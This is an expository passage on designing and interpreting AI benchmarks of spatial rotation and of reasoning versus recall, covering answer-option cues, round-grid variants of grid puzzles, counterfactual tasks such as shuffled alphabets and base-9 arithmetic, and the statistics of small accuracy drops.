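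### Rotation inside vision models

Mason and colleagues tested vision models that convert a picture into lists of numbers and do not answer questions. They generated 20,000 pairs of images for each of seven datasets, which included cube figures, rotated strings of characters and tabletop arrangements of fruit. Half of the pairs showed the same thing from two angles, and half included a mirror image. For each layer of 12 models, they trained a small classifier on the layer's output to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Such a classifier is also called a probe, but in this sense a probe reads a network's internal numbers and is not a shortened test item.

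Middle layers generally did better than final ones. When the viewpoint moved around a cube figure at a constant height, the classifier clearly beat chance using at least one layer of every model. When the height could vary too, the classifier had any success only with the largest version of DINOv3, a model from Meta, and only at around layer 18. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, since 11 of the 12 models failed the hardest version.

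A good probe score shows that a layer's output contains information that distinguishes a figure from its mirror image, but not that the network uses this information, because the classifier learned the distinction from more than 16,000 labelled pairs.

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, found a large gap between the accuracy of probes trained on vision models and the accuracy of language models' answers. Each picture in their benchmark shows a pattern of blue dots and a red copy that the generator has shifted, resized or turned. One type of question asks which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Probes trained on five vision models identified the direction 83 to 85 percent of the time, while open language models built on such networks scored 35 to 55 percent. Rotation was also hard for the probes, which scored 57 to 78 percent on it, compared with 97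 to 100 percent on shifts and changes of size.

### Habits that look like abilities or errors

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions in one part of Sophon. Counting the answers reveals this pattern immediately, but a similar pattern is harder to see when the model estimates an angle and the evaluator reports only the average error.

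Sophon's turns are spread evenly up to 45 degrees in either direction. By calculation, a solver that always answers 45 degrees would be wrong by 22.5 degrees on average, and one that always answers 22.5 would be wrong by 11.25. Gazak and colleagues trained Qwen on 1,000 rotation examples, and its average error fell from 22.3 to 10.5 degrees. This drop is weak evidence that Qwen learned to rotate objects, because 44 percent of its new answers were one of three values and it still chose the direction of the turn at chance.

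For this reason they also report the correlation between estimated and true angles, which is about zero for a solver that ignores the picture. For rotation in the polar version of the task, which uses a circular grid, the correlation was 0.69 for people and 0.47 for GPT-5.4. On an ordinary square grid, it was only 0.20 for people and 0.37 for GPT-5.4, so neither estimated the angle well.

A model that gives the same answer by default can also be right by chance. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of a cube figure, the second turned 15 degrees from the first, and asked for the direction and size of the turn. They tested six directions once each, and the model correctly named only the turn to the right. It answered "right" in four of the six trials, so this success may have been a coincidence. Six trials are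 too few for a reliable estimate, and GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

As in the TACIT puzzles, a model's choice of foil can show what it is getting wrong. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlipSet, in which a toy monkey sits on the far side of a card with characters on it and the model picks what the monkey sees. If the card reads 81, the options are 18 (the right answer), 81 (the camera's view), 78 (similar to the right answer) and 87 (unrelated). The 103 models averaged 9.0 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and chose the camera's view 75.9 percent of the time. Nearly all models made the same mistake, which the low score alone would not have revealed.

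However, FlipSet did not balance the positions of its foils. It puts the options in 12 orders, and the right answer takes each position three times, but the camera's view comes first in six and last in none. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score 25 percent and appear to take the camera's view 50 percent of the time. Two of the models, Falcon and OmniLMM, had exactly these figures. Position cannot explain the overall result, because the models chose the camera's view much more than half the time. But the imbalance shows that a designer has to balance the positions of every kind of foil as well as those of the right answer.

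The answer key is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues describe an upright card with the monkey facing its back. From there the monkey would see a blank card or, if the print showed through, a mirror image. In the answer key, the characters are instead rotated 180 degrees, which is how they would look from across a table if the card lay flat. This changes some of the answers, because a q looks like a p when mirrored but like a b when rotated. One model reasoned that the q would look like a p from the opposite side, and this was scored as an error. If the description of the scene is accurate, some of the answers scored as errors were correct.

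Control tasks tested 24 of the models on separate parts of the problem. The models averaged 90.4 percent when they only had to recognise that the monkey's view differed, 26.1 percent when they only had to rotate the characters, and 10.3 percent on the full task. Since 26.1 percent is about chance, the models on average showed hardly any ability to rotate the characters. This does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models have both component abilities but fail to combine them.

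Their argument relies on multiplying the two component scores to predict the score on the full task. A model that recognises the difference perfectly but guesses at rotation would have a predicted score of 25 percent, although it cannot rotate anything. The better evidence comes from individual models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 50.5 percent on rotation and 33.9 percent on the full task.

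### How the options change the score

The number and wording of the options can affect scores more than the pictures do. On Sophon questions where the red dots had to move towards or away from the centre, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.8 percent with two directions to choose from and 25.5 percent with six. The fall in chance accuracy from 50 to 16.7 percent explains only part of this drop. When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the model's score still fell from 0.70 to 0.11.

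Gazak and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. Models used rotation words in their answers when the list included them, even though nothing had turned, and the grading program took the last direction word in a response as the answer. Some of the drop may therefore come from grading. The short list also made the task easier, because "inward or outward" rules out every other kind of movement. Scores for rotation on the square grid did not change with the longer list.

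The order of the options also affected scores. One model that Gazak and colleagues had trained on Sophon went from 53 to 90 percent on rotation when they always put the right answer last.

*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rotation problem with and without answer options. It shows stacks of boxes or cans from two viewpoints. In one format, the solver writes down how many objects are visible in the second view but not the first. In the other, the solver chooses among five pictures with different objects highlighted. The table gives the scores for viewpoints 90 degrees apart.

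| Solver | Written number | Five options (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matches people in one format and is far behind them in the other, but the formats are not equivalent. The question in the version with options is reversed, and is about objects visible in the first view but not the second. In that version, the models were also wrongly told that the highlighted pictures showed the second view.

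The rules for making the options also create a cue. One foil highlights the objects visible in both views, so every object visible in the first view is in either this foil or the right answer, but not both. Another foil is the right answer with one object missing. A solver can usually find the right answer without looking at the second view, by picking the option that is the exact complement of one option and has one more object than another, but is otherwise the same as it. The cue disappears only when the generator had to replace one of these foils with a random one.

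Test-takers could exploit this cue, but there is no evidence that any did, and the models' low scores suggest that the models did not. Four options would avoid the cue if they covered every combination of including or omitting two objects, one that belongs in the answer and one that does not.

Tools can change a task just as options do. Hayashi and Hirata gave GPT-5.2 a program that rotated cube figures on command, and asked which of three figures could not be a rotated version of a fourth. The model scored between 50 and 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent without the program. When the program could also return every figure to a standard view, the model scored up to 97.5 percent. Matching figures then looked identical, so the model only had to compare flat pictures. An evaluator who saw only the highest score could easily have concluded that the model could rotate figures mentally.

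### Reading accuracy by angle

A model's response time is hard to interpret because it depends on the hardware and on how much text the model writes, so evaluators usually plot accuracy against angle instead. Mason and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the range of angles grew, and compared this fall with the rise in people's response times.

The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared process, because a solver that rotates nothing may do worse at larger angles too. As a figure turns in depth, some of its cubes disappear behind others and the two drawings look less alike. A control set with structure foils at the same angles helps separate these explanations. If accuracy falls just as much on the control set, the solver probably has trouble making out the figure rather than telling it from its mirror image.

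Outlines provide a sharper test. In a drawing without perspective, a figure's outline from behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front. In the layout with two base figures, if the lower figure has made half a turn about a vertical axis and the base figures are left-right reflections of each other on the page, the lower figure's outline matches the wrong base figure. Items like this are cue-conflict items for a solver that relies on outlines.

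The table gives the accuracy that each kind of solver should have with two options. These are predictions from the design, not results.

| Solver | Structure foils | Mirror foils, small turn in depth | Mirror foils, half turn about a vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells mirror forms apart at any angle | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Compares only lengths and angles of parts | near 100% | 50% | 50% |
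| Matches outlines | depends on the figures | above 50% | near 0% |
| Always chooses the left option | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A curve that stays near 100 percent at every angle is the best possible support for the claim that a model can recognise a figure after any turn, but it is not evidence that the model rotates anything. A solver that compared the sign of *h* for each drawing would produce the same flat curve, and psychologists take flat response times in people as a sign that they are comparing features. A falling curve is equally ambiguous, because the model could be rotating figures less precisely at larger angles or comparing pictures that look less and less alike.

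## Visual puzzles that models solve as text

A language model can transcribe a picture of a square grid into rows and columns of symbols and work from that text. A test of visual transformation then becomes a test of reading a grid and doing arithmetic on row and column numbers.

### Rotating a list

In a 3-by-3 grid with rows numbered from the top and columns from the left, a clockwise quarter turn moves the symbol at (row, column) to (column, 4 − row). The symbol at (1, 1), the top left corner, goes to (1, 3), the top right corner, and the one at (1, 2) goes to (2, 3). Applying the rule to all nine cells gives the turned grid below. The last column is a mirror foil, made by reflecting the original left to right and then turning it.

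| | Original | Turned clockwise | Mirror foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A B C | G D A | I F C |
| Row 2 | D E F | H E B | H E B |
| Row 3 | G H I | I F C | G D A |

Once the model has the list, it can solve the puzzle without the picture. Mirror foils do not prevent this, because the foil's list differs from the correct one in six of nine places. A larger angle does not make the task much harder either, since a half turn only requires applying the rule twice.

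Writing a grid out as text differs from the shortcut cues in earlier sections because a grid does not favour any answer. The cue-only ceiling for "the picture is a grid" is therefore chance. A blind test would not detect this route either, because a model without the picture has nothing to write out. To detect it, a designer has to read the model's reasoning or change the layout.

In *The Cartesian Shortcut*, Hu, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on more than 3,800 computer-drawn puzzles from nine visual benchmarks. A second model searched the reasoning for phrases such as "row 2" or "(x, y)" and found them in 57 percent of cases. These phrases show that Gemini wrote down coordinates, but not that it depended on them.

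### The same puzzles on a round grid

To test for dependence, Hu and colleagues redrew 53 kinds of puzzle in polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance and direction from a centre. Each row became a ring and each column a wedge. The puzzles ranged from folding and rotation to path counting, navigation and Sudoku. The team generated 100 pairs of square and round puzzles of each kind and tested 14 models.

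The first and last sectors of a round grid touch, which can change the answer to a puzzle about neighbours. Hu and colleagues blocked the join with a wall in some tasks and let the square version wrap around in others. The two versions had identical rules and answers on the large majority of tasks. On those tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.0 percent on the square version to 35.5 percent on the round one, about the same drop as across all tasks.

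The table shows percent accuracy, first on the square version and then on the round version. The human figures for single tasks come from only 20 questions per version.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-397B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 tasks | 83 → 36 | 77 → 39 | 73 → 35 | 95 → 89 |
| Turn a grid by 90 degrees | 98 → 31 | 100 → 87 | 100 → 73 | 100 → 100 |
| Turn a shape by 180 degrees about a marked point | 87 → 52 | 94 → 68 | 89 → 60 | 100 → 100 |
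| Match patterns to rotated copies | 72 → 52 | 91 → 87 | 81 → 62 | 100 → 100 |
| Find the centre of a rotation | 100 → 41 | 96 → 28 | 93 → 35 | 95 → 90 |
| Choose the mirror reflection | 84 → 42 | 98 → 58 | 94 → 56 | 100 → 100 |
| Count shaded cells | 94 → 2 | 88 → 7 | 72 → 7 | 100 → 100 |
| Fill in a Sudoku cell | 100 → 60 | 100 → 71 | 91 → 71 | 100 → 90 |
| Follow rising numbers through rooms | 89 → 91 | 84 → 93 | 82 → 94 | 100 → 100 |

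Results vary a lot across the rotation tasks, although the overall scores suggest a uniform collapse. GPT-5.2 kept 87 percent on two of them. The centre-of-rotation task is a less exact comparison because its round version uses a grid of a different size.

The drop on quarter turns is unlikely to come from harder arithmetic. A quarter turn of a disc with eight sectors moves every symbol two sectors along within its ring, which is a simpler rule than the one for a square. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell from 94 percent to 2 percent on counting shaded cells, which involves no transformation. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from errors in reading the picture, before any rotation.

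### Whether the round pictures were legible

Hu and colleagues tried to make the round pictures readable. They adjusted the innermost ring of each task to keep its cells from being too cramped. Where letter size mattered, they matched it across the two versions by adding white space to the square one. More than 50 people without specialised technical backgrounds then solved 2,120 of the puzzles, judged whether each picture was clear, and wrote out their full reasoning. A checker sent back incomplete solutions.

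These people scored 88.8 percent on the round puzzles and 94.5 percent on the square ones, and in most of the remaining cases they answered "I don't know". They took an average of 22 minutes per round puzzle and 19 per square one. This is good evidence that patient people could read the pictures, but not that they could read them at a glance.

For models, the evidence suggests the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro described each picture in words, then answered the question from that description alone. It gave the right grid size for 80.2 percent of square pictures and 20.8 percent of round ones. When the size was right, it solved 86.9 percent of square puzzles and 47.6 percent of round ones. Hu and colleagues take the second gap as a sign that the problem persists after controlling for perception. But the control is weak, because a description with the right grid size can still have a symbol in the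 wrong cell.

A milder distortion also suggests that models have trouble reading the grid. When Hu and colleagues bent square grids into a wave, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average on three tasks fell from 89 to 44 percent. A wavy grid has the same rows, columns and neighbours as a straight one, so a model able to trace the lines could still write out the same list. Telling models to convert round grids to square ones before solving changed their accuracy by less than 4 points. Models have presumably seen far more square grids than round or wavy ones, and Hu and colleagues leave open how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

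Models also appear to rely on text when they can. In the task with rising numbers, every room has its own number, and models tracked their position by writing notes such as "currently at 35, move to 45". They did as well on round grids as on square ones. In another task, the solver picks a piece so that no two neighbouring cells match. An early version marked the cells with numbers, and accuracy was similarly high on both layouts. After Hu and colleagues replaced the numbers with colours, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 percent on square grids and 28 percent on round ones.

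Written reasoning also helped much more on square puzzles, which are easy to write out, than on round ones. Going from minimal to maximum reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 26.6 to 77.4 percent on square puzzles and from 24.5 to 39.2 percent on round ones.

### Moving objects off the grid

*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that require writing coordinates. The model looks at rendered images of a three-dimensional scene with rulers in it, moves the camera, and types numerical commands, for example to thread a ring along a bent wire without touching it. Each attempt is scored out of 100, and collisions and unnecessary moves lower the score.

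Six families of spatial tasks come in two tiers of difficulty. The harder tier keeps the same task, and so the same plan for solving it, but makes the scene harder to read or the commands harder to work out. It may rotate the track or board out of line with the brick grid, cover part of the scene with opaque panels, or hide a stretch of track and show only a half-scale drawing of it. Across ten models, the mean score fell from 26.2 on the easier tier to 13.7 on the harder one, and the number of solved attempts fell from 22 to 12 out of 60.

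Since the harder tier mixes several changes, leaving the grid may account for only part of this fall. Shi and colleagues also tested that change alone on two tasks with the three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The mean score fell from 84.9 to 72.4 and collisions rose from 2.5 to 6.2 per attempt, but the models still solved both tasks every time. With only six comparisons, the size of the drop is uncertain. It is much smaller than the drop on round grids, perhaps because these models are stronger and could look again after a mistake.

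In another experiment, Shi and colleagues separated planning from reading the scene by giving models first a correct plan, then that plan and the exact positions of objects as text.

| | Pictures only | With a plan | With a plan and exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest models, score | 65.1 | 80.3 | 96.6 |
| Three strongest models, collisions | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Four weaker models, score | 10.9 | 35.3 | 81.8 |

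The weaker models could do most of the task once they were given a description of the scene. The polar study did not include an equivalent condition with an exact description of each round puzzle, which would have shown how much of its gap came from difficulty reading the puzzles. Designers can easily add this condition, because a program that draws a puzzle already has its contents as data.

### Whether a different route counts

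One side of the dispute holds that applying a rotation rule to coordinates counts as rotation. The rule gives the right result for any grid the solver can write down, including grids it has never seen, so it is a general method rather than a cue that happens to match the answers. We also don't require people to picture anything, since some solve rotation tests by describing the turns from one arm of the figure to the next.

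*Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) provides the best evidence for this side. McCarty and Morales adapted a task that psychologists had thought impossible to solve without a mental picture. The instructions are given entirely in words. For example, imagining a capital D, rotating it 90 degrees to the left, and attaching a capital J to the bottom produces a shape that looks like an umbrella. They wrote 48 new items to go with 12 published ones, and other people rated how well each answer fitted the intended picture.

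On a five-point scale, 100 people averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. More reasoning helped, as GPT-5 scored 2.04 at its lowest reasoning setting. Having OpenAI's o3 generate an image at each step lowered its score from 3.13 to 2.77, although mistakes by the image generator may explain the drop.

These results bear on an old argument in psychology over whether mental imagery uses picture-like representations or descriptions closer to sentences. People who report having no mental images do nearly as well as others on many imagery tasks, and often describe using verbal strategies. McCarty and Morales conclude that language alone may be enough. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because the leading models had probably been trained on images too, and nobody observed what format the models used internally. The comparison with people was also uneven, because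 the models could write out intermediate steps while the people were not allowed to draw.

The other side replies that the benchmarks were presented as tests of visual ability. If a model identifies a rotated square grid 98 percent of the time but a rotated round one only 31 percent of the time, the 98 percent score does not support a general claim about its visual reasoning. Beger and colleagues found a similar gap on ConceptARC, where models did much worse on images than on text versions that represent colours as numbers. On images, the models were better at stating the intended rule than at applying it.

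I think each side is right about a different claim. Arithmetic on coordinates is a legitimate way to transform a shape, and it is a shortcut only if the claim was about seeing. The low scores on round grids do not show that models cannot rotate shapes, because the same models failed to count cells on those grids.

### Code and other tools

Access to code widens the gap between the two claims. One line of code in a common programming language can rotate a grid that is already stored as a list, so the model only has to recognise that the puzzle requires a rotation and pass the right list to the program.

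Code helps less when the model still has to interpret pictures. GPT-5.2 gained little from Hayashi and Hirata's program for rotating cube figures. Even when told to turn each figure through a full circle and look for a matching view, which removed the need to plan the rotations, the model scored 52.5 percent in a single run, about the same as without the program. Given a long row of snapshots, it often went back to describing the figure in words. The program handled the rotation, but the model still struggled to compare the views.

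### Naming the route in the claim

Designers could try to prevent transcription by using pictures without a grid. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) presents rotation, folding and assembly puzzles as free-standing shapes, with mirror images among the wrong answers. People averaged about 80 percent, and none of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, reached 50. The missing grid may not explain the low scores, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those models, scored only 38 percent on Hu and colleagues' square grids. Redrawing the same puzzle in several layouts would better test whether the grid matters.

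Even better, the designer can state in the claim which forms of input, written working and tools the model may use, and then choose a comparison that tests that claim.

| Claim | Input | Permitted working | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can work out the result of a rotation | Exact text | Written notes, no code | Familiar and unfamiliar shapes |
| The model can do so from a picture | Picture only | Written notes, no code | Square, wavy and round versions, each also as exact text |
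| The model can solve rotation puzzles with tools | Picture and named tools | Notes and code | The same items with each tool removed in turn |

Forbidding written notes would be a poor substitute for this. It would stop models from solving the puzzle as text, but it would also hold back a model that needs notes to keep track of what it has seen. Evaluators could not tell which of these effects had caused a low score.

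## Building a test of reasoning rather than recall

To tell whether a model reasons through a problem or recalls a similar one from training, designers keep the required reasoning the same and change what the model could have remembered or matched, such as names, numbers, symbols or a background rule. A drop in accuracy then suggests recall, but it is often difficult to interpret because many changes also make the problem harder.

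### Changes that leave the steps alone

The problem "Ana buys 3 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" requires multiplying and then subtracting. Some changes to the problem preserve those steps better than others.

| Change | Example | Effect on the required steps |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Ana becomes Tunde, and the pens become lemons | None |
| New numbers of similar size | 4 boxes of 7, with 6 given away | Almost none |
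| Much larger numbers | 37 boxes of 86 | Same plan, harder arithmetic |
| New background rule | All numbers are in base 9 | Same plan, unfamiliar arithmetic |
| Irrelevant statement | Two of the pens are blue | The solver must also decide what matters |
| Extra condition | Every third box contains two more pens | At least one more step |

A drop in score after either of the first two changes is the best evidence of recall. Changing only the names is a weak test, because the answer stays the same and a model that recognises the numbers can still recite it.

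A new background rule should also change the right answer. In base 9, digits run from 0 to 8, so to add 45 and 36 a solver adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, writes 2, carries one nine, and gets 82. The base-10 answer is 81, so this item exposes a model that ignores the rule. But 12 + 13 is 25 in both bases. If a designer draws two-digit base-9 numbers at random, about 24 percent of the sums look the same in base 10, and a model that ignores the rule gets all of those right.

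### Letter-string analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter puzzles to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. Some puzzles required replacing a letter with the next one, and others removing a repeated letter or sorting the string. Harder puzzles added a generalisation, such as applying a change seen in single letters to pairs of letters. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right 64 percent of the time.

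The alphabet is extremely common in training text, so a model could produce *m* after *l* without a general idea of "next". In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore put a shuffled alphabet in the prompt and asked for answers based on it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did this more systematically, using 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, as well as others made entirely of symbols.

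One of their prompts used an alphabet in which *b* and *u* had swapped places. Replacing the last letter of *r s t b* with the next letter gives *r s t v* in that alphabet and *r s t c* in the usual one. The same change turns *i j k l* into *i j k m* in both alphabets, so that puzzle would not show whether a solver had used the new one.

On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4 percent across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8 percent for GPT-3 and 45.2 percent for GPT-4. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles. On puzzles with one generalisation, people also did much worse with symbols. On those with three, both people and models did so badly with the ordinary alphabet that their scores had little room to fall.

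The comparison also depends on which people are tested. Lewis and Mitchell's paid online participants did better than the students on the simplest puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, where most of GPT-3's advantage had been.

Lewis and Mitchell altered a second task from the original study, in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a 3-by-3 grid of digits.

| | Original grids | Blank in a random place | Symbols in place of digits |
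|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Webb and colleagues invented this task, so a model could not simply have memorised its problems. Replacing the digits made little difference, but moving the blank made a large one. In the original grids the blank always came last, so the answer was whatever continued the text. GPT-4 correctly said where the blank was in nine out of nine checks, so the new layout probably did not confuse it. Its original score may have depended on continuing a sequence, which is a narrower skill than finding the rule behind a grid.

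### Whether a new alphabet requires counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabets had introduced a different task. They argued that using a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions by counting along a list, which language models were known to do badly.

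They tested this by letting a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it did mostly to look up letters' positions. Their error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people did. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a simpler rule that also fit the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to sort them.

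Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. To continue a sequence, a solver only needs to know which letter comes next, not that *b* is the sixth letter. Their own checks support this. When asked about letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97 percent of the time. Counting is a more plausible obstacle in sorting puzzles, where the solver has to compare letters that are far apart.

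The experiment with code also changed how much GPT-4 could reason before answering. The prompt for ordinary GPT-4 required the answer with no explanation, whereas the version with code could reason at length first. Either the ability to count or the extra reasoning could have raised the score. A designer could separate them by adding one condition with written reasoning but no code, and another that prints each letter's position beside it. The reply does establish that GPT-4's failures on shuffled alphabets did not come from a general inability to draw analogies.

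### Changing the background rule

The shuffled alphabet is an example of what Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call a *counterfactual task*. They write a task as a function

y = f_w(x)

where *x* is the problem, *y* the answer and *w* the conditions that everyone normally takes for granted, such as base 10. An ordinary test varies *x*. Wu and colleagues varied *w* in 11 tasks and asked whether a model that could do the task under the usual conditions could still do it. The table shows some results for GPT-4 as it was in March 2023, when the prompt told it to think step by step.

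| Task | Changed condition | Usual | Changed | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Work out what a program returns | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (chance 50%) | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Find the third card of a set | Altered rule for one attribute | 100% | 61% | 96% |
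| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

A model might fail under a changed rule because it misread or ignored the instruction. The *comprehension check* tests for this with a much easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, Wu and colleagues asked for the number after a given one, such as 20 after 18. GPT-4 got 90 percent of these right, so misreading the rule is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. However, a model can pass this check without knowing how to carry.

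Wu and colleagues' programming results show how much it matters whether a change to a task affects the answer. When they asked GPT-4 for programs in a language that numbers list items from 1, its success rate fell from 87 to 68 percent across 164 problems. On 111 of those problems, the ordinary program would have passed the tests anyway. On the other 53, the rate fell from 83 to 41 percent, about twice the overall drop.

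GPT-4's results across number bases fit familiarity better than difficulty. It did much worse in bases 9 and 11 than in base 10, scoring 57 percent in base 11. Base 9 could be considered harder than base 10 because its sums tend to have more digits, and base 11 because it has an additional digit symbol. But each standard makes the other base easier than base 10, so neither standard explains both drops. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, scoring 60 and 74 percent.

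Other tasks were harder to match. When Wu and colleagues asked for a note from a well-known melody in an unusual key, a solver could recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, as musicians often do, which would take two steps instead of one.

Worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic. With 16 of them in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88 percent accuracy in base 9. Wu and colleagues concluded that models both reason and recite, since models usually beat chance under the changed rules, and those that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the changed ones too. These figures come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones.

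The later paper *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in another sense, to mean what a program would have returned if one input had been different. For example, if a program adds a hidden number to its input and returned 10 for an input of 3, a solver must infer that the hidden number is 7 before working out what the program would have returned for 5. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect when they only had to work out the effect of changing an input, but scored below half when they also had to infer something hidden. This gap does not suggest that the models relied on recall, because the harder questions require an extra step.

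### New numbers in old problems

GSM8K is a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and models may well have trained on some of its test questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

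The paper concluded that language models match patterns and do not reason formally. It also reported that accuracy fell as questions included more conditions, but longer problems give any solver more chances to make a mistake. A solver that always chooses the right operations and performs each correctly 98 percent of the time would correctly solve 94 percent of three-step problems and 89 percent of six-step ones.

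The new numbers were also larger. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) noticed that one original question had 62 toys, while its template drew totals between 100 and 500. They measured how often a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, made mistakes in plain addition. From this they estimated that it would get all the sums in that question right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, although it comes from a single template.

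### Why a small drop may be noise

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original questions and 85 of 100 new versions. If it solves each question with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score on *N* questions is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

which is 3 percentage points for *p* = 0.9 and *N* = 100. For the difference between two such scores, it is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. Even if the change made no difference at all, the score would drop by 5 points or more about one time in seven.

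Because each new version has an original, the designer can do better by comparing the questions in pairs. Say 8 questions went from right to wrong, 3 went from wrong to right, and the rest stayed the same. If the change had no effect, each of those 11 questions would be equally likely to go either way, and 8 or more would go from right to wrong about 11 percent of the time. If instead 5 questions had gone from right to wrong and none the other way, the drop would still be 5 points, but all 5 would go that way by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

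Fifty versions of one question carry less information than 50 separate questions because the versions tend to be easy or hard together, so adding versions can't fully make up for having few originals. If all the questions are separate and each condition uses a different set, a designer would need nearly 700 per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

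Variation between sets of questions can also look more striking than it is. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it noteworthy how much a model's accuracy varied across their 50 sets of 100 questions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored between about 69 and 81 percent. If each answer independently had a 75 percent chance of being correct, the highest and lowest of 50 scores would typically differ by about 19 points. The actual difference was only about 12 points, presumably because the model nearly always solved some templates and nearly always failed others.

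Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original open models with these problems in mind. Their statistical model was

log-odds of a correct answer = a_t + bV + cγ

*a_t* is the baseline for template *t*, *b* is the effect of being a new version, *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and γ measures the size of the numbers as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. Without γ, Długosz and colleagues found a significant effect for only 8 of the 20 models. The new numbers tended to be larger across the dataset, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After γ was included, the effect was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models.

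Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompts to look for causes. The drop disappeared for phi-2, a small model, when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that calculation was the problem. It disappeared for gemma-2b, another small model, when the worked examples listed the known quantities before the solution. Two models showed a drop only with the original prompt and were little affected by the size of the numbers. The researchers could explain these drops only by reliance on learned patterns.

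The other 12 models may also have dropped, since a test with 100 originals will miss many real drops of a few points. In the first study, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than on the new versions, but this could still be luck. All of them answered the same 100 originals, so if those questions happened to be slightly easier than their new versions, nearly every model would show a drop.

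### Irrelevant statements

The largest drops in accuracy in the 2024 paper came from adding a statement that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent on such problems, and one small model's fell by more than 65 points.

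*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new statements, and accuracy again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was irrelevant. It accepted only 117 and rejected cases like a second price for the same item, which a careful reader might use. On those 117 problems, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

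This gap has closed on clearly worded problems. The improvement came mainly from the clearer wording rather than from better models, because GPT-4o, which did so badly in 2024, also showed almost no drop. People usually mention a detail for a reason, and a model that assumes five small kiwis are unwanted is guessing what the question means.

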